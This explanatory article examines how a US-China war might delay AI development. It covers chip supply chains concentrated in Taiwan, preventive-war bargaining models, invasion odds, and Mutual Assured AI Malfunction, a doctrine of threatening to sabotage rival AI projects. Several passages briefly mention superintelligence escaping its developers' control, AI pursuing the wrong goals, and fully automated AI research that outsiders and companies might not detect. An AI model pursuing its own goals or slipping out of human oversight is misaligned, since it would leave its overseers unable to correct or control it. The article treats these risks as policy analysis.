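# Great-power war over AI: what it would destroy, what it would cost and how long it would delay AI

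## What AI development needs and what a war could destroy

A great-power war over artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible armed conflict, most plausibly between the United States and China, in which rivalry over AI helps to start the fighting or the fighting wrecks the industry that AI depends on. In this scenario, attacks destroy plants that make advanced chips and some of the data centers that house them. Many people may die, but humanity and most of its knowledge survive. AI development falls back for lack of hardware and reaches its later milestones years after it would have in peacetime. No war of this kind has happened. Whether one would delay AI this way depends on what AI development consumes, where those things come from and how hard they are to replace.

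The main physical input to AI development is compute, the computing power used to build and run AI. Training a model and running it for users both take enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In late 2026 the strongest AI models can often complete programming jobs on their own that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors, so AI research now needs chips for some of its labour as well as for its experiments.

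### From chip design to electricity

A finished AI chip contains several pieces of silicon, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them, storing data and feeding it to them quickly. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A shortage of any of these parts holds up production of the whole chip.

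American companies lead in AI chip design. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, and a similar share of the main kind of advanced packaging. Designs consist of files and the skill of the engineers who made them, so a war could not destroy them the way it could destroy a factory.

Printing the finest patterns on silicon takes an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) describes a 2024 report that ASML can switch the machines off remotely if an invader seizes them. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced lithography. As a result, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process, compared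 with roughly 224 million on the process that will make Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese firms will have advanced lithography machines of their own before 2030.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the chief user of ASML's EUV machines, dominates that second process. Most of its chip plants, or fabs, are in Taiwan. Kumar credits TSMC with more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, and DW gives the same share for the most advanced chips used in AI. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at only 62%, probably because the sources define "most advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, since a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC also held 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026,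 according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan, but that market includes older and simpler chips.

TSMC's competitors Intel and Samsung both had devices from the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that getting a chip designed for one company's process to work on another's takes years, and that a new fab takes two to three years to build even in peacetime.

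HBM comes mainly from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. A war that stayed close to Taiwan might not damage their plants, but it would hit the next step, advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a finished chip. The leading method is TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate process, or CoWoS. Packaging was the first big bottleneck of the AI boom, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, and it may be more concentrated than the fabs themselves. TSMC makes some chips in Arizona, but Stratechery notes that they have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Nearly all AI chips pass through Taiwanese packaging plants, which is why Epoch AI can use customs records to track where they end up. Without packaging, a country with working fabs and ample memory still could not make AI chips.

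Taiwan also helps make the servers that hold the chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners on the island, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

The chips then go into data centers, which are mostly American-owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of global AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. The largest single site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Two years earlier, the largest site held about 80,000, and Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled roughly every seven months since.

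All of this takes electricity. A one-gigawatt site uses as much as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. Power is the step where China is ahead. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese building programme that could help the country narrow the AI gap. China is also strong in raw materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy originates there. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debate focuses on semiconductors, leading models and cloud computing, which makes the United States look stronger than it is and hides such dependencies. That is a fair warning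 about a long contest, but for now chips are scarcer than power. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in early 2026 that cloud companies had arranged their electricity years ahead and that chips were now their bottleneck.

### How American and Chinese compute compare

Since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported from the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% by number of chips, but many are weaker models.

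Production is even more lopsided. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably among the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated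 how much heat the units could remove and so how much computing equipment the buildings could power, and then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were installed. They found only two other data centers in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

These figures understate what Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That would be nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, which is above Epoch AI's range, though older chips would yield less computing for the same power. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, about a million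 H100-equivalents in 2026 according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. A war would presumably end both the smuggling and the renting.

America's large lead in compute has not brought an equally large lead in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the American lead in models is generally thought to be a matter of months, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, appeared to narrow it. Copying may partly explain why the gap is so small, since American firms accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models.

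The loss of Taiwan would affect the American and Chinese AI industries unequally. Nvidia's output depends almost completely on Taiwan. Huawei's also depended heavily on it until recently, and a teardown of its best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's newer chips to rely much more on SMIC, and about two thirds of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 probably use memory that Chinese firms can supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* therefore predicts that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less, unless the Chinese fabs are bombed too. Epoch AI also finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, but this figure covers all kinds of chips across the whole economy, including those in cars and appliances. China could therefore suffer more economic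 damage than the United States and still lose less of its AI chip production.

### New chips, installed chips and knowledge

A war could cut off the supply of new chips, destroy chips already installed, or damage the knowledge of how to build AI. These losses would have quite different effects.

Each year's production of AI chips is large compared with the installed base because the industry is growing so fast. At the beginning of 2026 the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents installed, drawing more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds that installed computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, or doubled about every nine months.

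If total sales to date grow at the same pace, the most recent year's chips make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the compute ever sold. At that pace, an undamaged supply chain would need only about nine months to produce as much compute as the entire existing stock. No supply chain would keep to its peacetime trend during a great-power war, and new chips can't be used until there are powered data centers to hold them. Still, this rate of production is why the fabs and packaging plants matter so much. If a war destroyed data centers but spared the fabs, the industry could fill new data centers with newer chips. Losing the fabs instead would leave developers with roughly the compute they have, without the growth they were counting on, and the stock would slowly shrink as chips failed and nobody could replace them.

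The flow of new chips is also more concentrated than the stock of existing ones. It passes through a small number of plants, most of them in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. The stock is spread over many sites, largely on the American mainland. Adding Nvidia's 2026 output to the stock at the start of the year gives some 38 million H100-equivalents, of which the world's biggest site holds about 3%. The 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites showed that data centers are vulnerable, but destroying most of the stock would take a far larger war than halting most of the flow.

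Knowledge is much harder to destroy than either. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Some developers, including Moonshot, publish their weights for anyone to download, so no attack could reach every copy. A company that guards its best model closely will keep fewer copies and runs a greater risk of losing it. The methods for training models are recorded in papers and code, and known to researchers on several continents. Those researchers could keep looking for algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capable AI out of the same compute, but they would have fewer chips to test their ideas on.

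Two kinds of expertise are vulnerable. The first is chipmaking skill, which is far harder to move than a file of model weights. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that much of TSMC's edge reportedly lies in its engineers, some of it in a small number of individuals, and questions whether a conqueror could win their cooperation or recreate the talent after a war. Kumar writes that Washington has considered plans to evacuate them. If they were killed or scattered, restoring chip production would take longer than rebuilding the fabs. The second is the expertise of AI models themselves. To the extent that they now do AI research, losing the chips they run on would also remove part of the skilled workforce, even though the weights survive.

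### What counts as a delay

Delay here means how much later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the war. If AI able to do a certain job would have arrived in 2030 and the war pushes it to 2034, the delay for that capability is four years. In symbols, for a capability *c*,

*D(c) = t*<sub>war</sub>*(c) − t*<sub>peace</sub>*(c)*.

Once a war has happened, nobody can observe when AI would have reached a given capability without it, so every estimate of the delay rests on a forecast of peacetime progress. The delay may also differ from the time that chip factories stand idle. Three years without new chips could delay AI by less than three years if better methods make up part of the loss, or if work afterwards goes faster than it did before the war. The delay could be longer than three years if the war also disperses engineers or cuts off funding. It may also vary between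 capabilities and between countries.

Destroying chip plants and data centers would delay AI development but would not by itself end it. People who still had the weights, the methods and the general ability to build complex machines could resume where they stopped, and the governments and companies that wanted AI before the war might want it more afterwards. Development would end for good only if that knowledge were lost everywhere, industry collapsed for generations, or every capable state permanently decided not to continue.

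## How rivalry over AI could lead to war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive war is one it starts because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Preventive war is hard to explain as a rational choice because fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division of whatever they disagree about should leave both better off than a war would.

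The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One of his answers is that states have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve, so they may misjudge each other. Another is that two states may fail to strike a bargain they both consider good, because one of them would break it later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to promises that states cannot be trusted to keep, and showed that large, rapid shifts in power make those promises unreliable. A rising state can promise to show restraint once it is strong, but nobody can force it to keep the promise.

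### A bargain that would not hold

Suppose a declining state and a rising state have to divide something worth 100 points in each of two periods. Either can go to war in either period. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 10% chance in the second.

Fighting now gives the decliner 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 points on average and the riser 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Together they get 20 points less than the 200 available, so both would do better with a 70–30 split in each period, which would give them 140 and 60. But the riser would not accept 30 points in the second period, because it could then go to war and expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. That leaves the decliner at most 20 points in the second period. Even if the riser gave up all 100 points in the first, the decliner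 would end up with at most 120, which is less than the 130 it expects from fighting now. It therefore attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything and both know the 70–30 split would leave them better off.

The bargain fails because the balance of power shifts. If the decliner's chance of winning stayed at 70%, the riser could expect only 20 points from a later war, so the 70–30 split would hold.

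*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The American research organization RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Each has a counterpart in the example, and a modest change in any one of them can be enough to make peace possible.

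| Assumption changed | Decliner's gain from fighting now | Most it could gain from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 120 | War |
| Smaller shift: a 30% chance of winning later instead of 10% | 130 | 140 | Peace possible |
| Less effective attack: a 60% chance of winning now instead of 70% | 110 | 120 | Peace possible |
| Costlier war: 20 points for each side instead of 10 | 120 | 130 | Peace possible |
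| Conflict less certain: an even chance that the riser will later accept an equal split | 130 | 135 | Peace possible |

### Whether AGI would shift power enough

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which the pressure to act early might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version reaches the same conclusion but compares "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. This category is broader because a state could sabotage a rival's AI projects without starting a war.

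Judging by the four variables, a state that alone has AGI might be more likely to attack than one that is behind. The state that is behind has to guess how close its rival is to AGI and how much AGI will matter, and the rival may already be stronger. A state that has AGI knows more about what it would lose by sharing it, and may expect its new capabilities to reduce its losses in an attack and make the attack more effective. But a monopoly does not make war inevitable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly.

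The motive also affects what a war could delay. A war to prevent a monopoly would begin before AGI exists, so it could delay AGI itself. A war to preserve a monopoly would begin after AGI had arrived, so it might delay only the rival's version or later milestones such as superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

According to the RAND work that Clark quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. AI that quickly improved itself would leave less time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that telling political leaders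 how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to use force.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about what AGI will do might increase the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Fearon doubts that AGI would change the balance of power enough to justify such a war. The argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a volume of essays that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on how its forces compared with its enemy's. A nuclear-armed state can deter invasion even if its army would lose, because it can destroy some of the attacker's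 cities. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

AGI could undo this only by enabling either a first strike that left the enemy unable to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling bombs in or delivering them by sea. Fearon concludes that a country made far richer by AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear power, and would gain only limited leverage over it.

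Nuclear weapons shrink the shift in power and greatly increase the losses from war. If each side in the example lost 200 points by going to war instead of 10, the decliner would expect a net loss of 60 points from fighting now, and any division of the stakes would be better. This is a strong reason to expect the United States and China not to start an all-out war over AGI. But nuclear weapons protect a nuclear power's own territory better than they protect anything else. Fearon thinks that nuclear rivals in an intense dispute compete over who will run the greater risk of escalation, and he names Taiwan among the issues that could bring them to that point. AGI might also help a state seize territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan.

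Karl Mueller's essay in Kreps and colleagues gives more weight to perception. Leaders who feared that AGI could disarm a nuclear power might attack even if it never could. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, but notes that deterrence would also have to fail. A major war would be so plainly destructive that great powers should find it the easiest kind to deter. Smaller attacks are harder to prevent because attackers may expect to lose little or may be able to conceal them, and a small conflict can grow into a large one. Desperate leaders can also go to war despite the risks, as Japan's did against the United States in 1941.

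China might not want to attack American AI projects. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, learn from the American work through espionage, and then try to put the technology to better use. This plan looks realistic because Chinese models are only months behind. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, expect the major powers to reach each important stage of AI at nearly the same time. They add that nobody would be sure how large a temporary lead was or how long it would last, which gives states less reason for drastic action. A very fast, self-reinforcing advance in AI would undermine both reasons for optimism.

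Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress would make war more or less likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI, when states can easily misread each other, and that faster and more visible progress would be safer. Such progress would help prevent wars that come from misjudgment, but it would not solve the commitment problem, since the two states in the example fight even though they know everything about each other. Faster progress would make that problem worse by giving the weaker side less time to adjust. Openness about progress therefore seems more likely than speed to reduce the risk.

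*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China, beginning with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the situation less stable. Adding dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals, can make cooperation worthwhile. These results depend on the payoffs that Root assigns to each outcome, so they show how rivalry could lead to sabotage, but not how likely that is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

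### Taiwan's chip plants as a shield and a target

Taiwan makes preventive action against American AI look easier, because China could cut off most of the American supply of AI chips by attacking TSMC's plants there, without striking the United States itself. In the RAND framework's terms, such an attack might be unusually effective, and Chinese leaders might hope that it carried a lower risk of nuclear retaliation.

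For years many analysts thought that Taiwan's chip plants protected the island. According to the "silicon shield" argument, China and the United States would lose too much if a war interrupted chip production. China would therefore hesitate to attack, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. The controls limit China's access to the best Taiwanese chips, so China has less to lose if production stops. The United States still relies on those chips for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders came to fear that this lead was about to become permanent, taking Taiwan could serve to deprive American companies of chips as well as to bring the island under Beijing's control.

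China could achieve the second aim without an invasion by destroying the plants with missiles, as Stratechery points out. It argues that this would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. To reduce that risk, Stratechery proposes keeping China dependent on Taiwan by selling China Nvidia chips and letting Huawei buy from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

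Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view and has compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Selling chips would give China a reason to leave TSMC alone, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute. Withholding them protects the American lead but, by the logic of preventive war, makes China more tempted to attack TSMC, the source of that lead.

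Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think that the silicon shield is real but that people misunderstand how it works. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong reason to seize its plants. Conquest would be self-defeating because TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands, specialty chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States, among other things, and no conqueror could take over the whole supply chain. By contrast, when Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, it could use the oil.

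That is a good argument against invading Taiwan to get its chips. It is much weaker against an attack meant to deny them to the United States, because China would not need the plants to work afterwards. Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that expects to lose access anyway has less to gain by keeping the peace. Chinese leaders who have watched the United States tighten chip controls might well expect to lose access.

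The incentive to attack should fade as chip production moves abroad. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2025, and Goldstein (2026) says in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the company is now investing $250 billion in ten American plants. Once the United States can make and package enough chips at home, destroying the Taiwanese plants will do less damage to its AI industry. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Until then, moving production could increase the danger, because Chinese leaders who wanted to use this leverage over the United States would know they were losing it.

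Moving production could also change how willing the United States is to fight. If it no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it would have one less reason to defend the island, which might weaken deterrence just as China's AI-related motive for attacking disappeared. Goldstein instead worries that TSMC's American investments will give the United States a larger economic stake in Taiwan and help draw it into a war.

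Chips probably wouldn't decide the matter for China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will remain the most important consideration. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to eventually settling Taiwan's status, and it wanted the island long before TSMC's chips were used to train AI models. China's weak economy and doubts about its army's readiness are reasons to wait, whatever happens in AI.

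Chinese leaders may also think that American companies exaggerate how near or how important AGI is. China has put much of its effort into using AI in areas such as robotics, and some of its researchers are exploring routes to advanced AI other than large language models. A government with these priorities would have little reason to risk a war over a few years' supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn, however, that rapid American progress, continued export controls and talk of winning the race could change Beijing's mind. For now, AI could affect the timing of an attack on Taiwan or tip a close decision, but it is probably not a sufficient reason to attack.

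### A Taiwan war that starts for other reasons

A war over Taiwan could devastate the AI industry even if AI played no part in causing it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters have neglected this possibility. China has been building barges for landing troops and practising amphibious operations with civilian ferries. Its frequent exercises around Taiwan could turn into a blockade at short notice. Chinese leaders may also have a preventive motive unrelated to AI, if they see the next few years as their best opportunity before slower growth and a shrinking population weaken China relative to the United States.

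The political calendar adds to the risk. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The order doesn't mean he has decided to invade. The Communist Party congress in late 2027 could be his last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

AI could become a target once such a war was under way. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that either country might attack the other's AI sector to pressure it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Leaders who had paid little attention to AGI might also come to see its importance during the fighting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that this could lead to attacks on fabs and data centers. If Taiwan's fabs survived, access to their chips could become part of a peace settlement. The war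 might then shift compute towards China without causing a long delay for everyone.

The post cites Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, which put the chance of a Chinese invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author considered the 22% figure a bit high. Other markets gave higher odds for more limited conflicts, and the invasion figures probably leave out blockades.

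These odds date from mid-2026 at the latest, so they need some adjustment. Together they imply that if China has not invaded by the end of 2027, there is about a 19% chance that it will in the following two years, or roughly 10% a year. Applying the same rate from December 2026 gives about a 28% chance of an invasion before 2030. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that the risk stays constant and that people betting play money can judge it well.

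The chance that an invasion of Taiwan leads to a great-power war is lower than the chance of the invasion itself, because the United States might not join in. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention growing doubts about whether Americans would risk a war with China over Taiwan. Some analysts think they should not. Goldstein, for example, argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify American intervention. But a blockade could also lead to war if the United States tried to break it, and the odds of an invasion would not include that possibility.

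The probability that war delays AGI also depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A Taiwan war is much more likely to interrupt progress if AGI is due in the late 2030s than if it is due by 2028, because there would be more than a decade in which the war could start.

In late 2026 the dispute was unresolved but had not led to war. Donald Trump and Xi met in May, but Pham and Scholten call the summit inconclusive, with no concrete framework for tariffs or export controls. Goldstein wrote in November that officials in Taipei were still telling the American foreign-policy establishment that Taiwan was indispensable to the United States. The 2027 date for China's military readiness was then only weeks away, and the United States would still need Taiwanese chips for years.

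## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Besides going to war or waiting, a government that fears a rival's AI could damage the rival's AI projects, or threaten to damage them in the hope that the rival slows down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, centres on this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their term, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

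### How the threat would work

A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it might develop weapons that no other country could match, perhaps even a way around nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to see either outcome as a threat to their survival and to disable the project before it succeeds. They think sabotage is so easy that the leading AI powers are already in this position, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), without any treaty.

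Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either the American or the Chinese government thinks in terms of this kind of deterrence yet, so it is more a forecast than a description of current policy. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS urged American policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so Washington does not seem to have settled the question.

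The threatened measures escalate in steps, starting with spying to find out what a rival is building. Hackers or insiders might then sabotage it covertly, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, a state could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), extends the range of measures to nuclear weapons, but expects China to be far less willing to use the severe measures than the mild ones.

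Without some preparation, a government might launch a surprise attack based on a guess. Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a cyberattack on a training run is not mistaken for the start of a war. Governments would also discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable. Companies would build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival suspects a bid for dominance. Eventually the two sides could verify where each other's chips are and use AI to help inspect data centers.

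A simple model shows why a threat of sabotage might discourage racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and the AGI carries greater risks if that country raced. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 40. If both countries choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first, but a country that races alone has a 90% chance. If the winner raced, both countries lose 20 points because of the added risk.

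| | No sabotage | Sabotage holds a lone racer to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races alone | 76 for the racer, 28 for the other | 60 each |
| Both race | 50 each | 50 each |

Without sabotage, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 points when they could have had 70. If sabotage can cancel a lone racer's advantage, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other country does.

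The second column assumes that sabotage costs nothing, works reliably and never provokes retaliation, and that a country sabotages a rival only if the rival races. But in Root's one-off game, each country sabotages the other whether or not the other races. MAIM can deter a rival from racing only if the rival expects to be safe from attack when it doesn't race.

The risks of AGI might encourage restraint without any threats. Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, although countries may still race. In the example, raising the loss from 20 points to 70 would cut a lone racer's payoff to 31, below the 70 it could get by holding back. But a country that held back while the other raced would get −17, worse than the zero it would get by racing too, so mistrust could still push both into a race. *A Game-Theory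 Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before a rival's AI project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

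| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Action to deter | Nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's society | At first, only the AI project |
| What keeps the threat alive | Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to sabotage |
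| Sign that it is time to act | A missile launch or an explosion | Gradual progress, mostly inside companies |
| Knowing who attacked | Essential | Unnecessary, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until a more verifiable arrangement replaces it |

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes a first strike official policy, whereas peace under MAD relied on each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge a preemptive scheme by the standards of a retaliatory one, and that MAD has worked even though reality never quite matched its assumptions.

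MAIM need not copy MAD to work, but it gives leaders more reason to act early in a crisis, the same pressure that makes preventive wars possible. Under MAD, a president who receives an uncertain warning of a missile attack can wait, because the country's submarines will still be able to retaliate. A president who receives an uncertain report that a rival is close to superintelligence has less reason to wait, because the rival may soon be able to prevent any attack.

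### Visibility and red lines

A state can stop a dangerous project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They expected the two sides to watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would reduce it. Spies also don't need a new doctrine to watch AI companies, most of which have very lax security.

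But a policy of sabotage could still make mistakes more dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is on the verge of superintelligence may panic and then find out that it was wrong. If it has committed itself to attacking in that situation, it may attack before it finds out. Even good espionage would not remove the problem because, as Delaney points out, China could learn exactly what American companies were doing and still misjudge what would come of it. One policy that Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, which would make AI projects easier to watch but also make model weights easier to steal.

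A further problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without people. But a country could approach that point through many small increases in computing power and automation, none alarming enough to justify an attack. With AI already doing so much of the work, an outsider would struggle to tell when people were no longer needed, and the companies themselves might not notice.

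David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the critique *Refining MAIM*, raised the opposite worry, that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the process at months to years. If it were faster, they argue, the same inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety.

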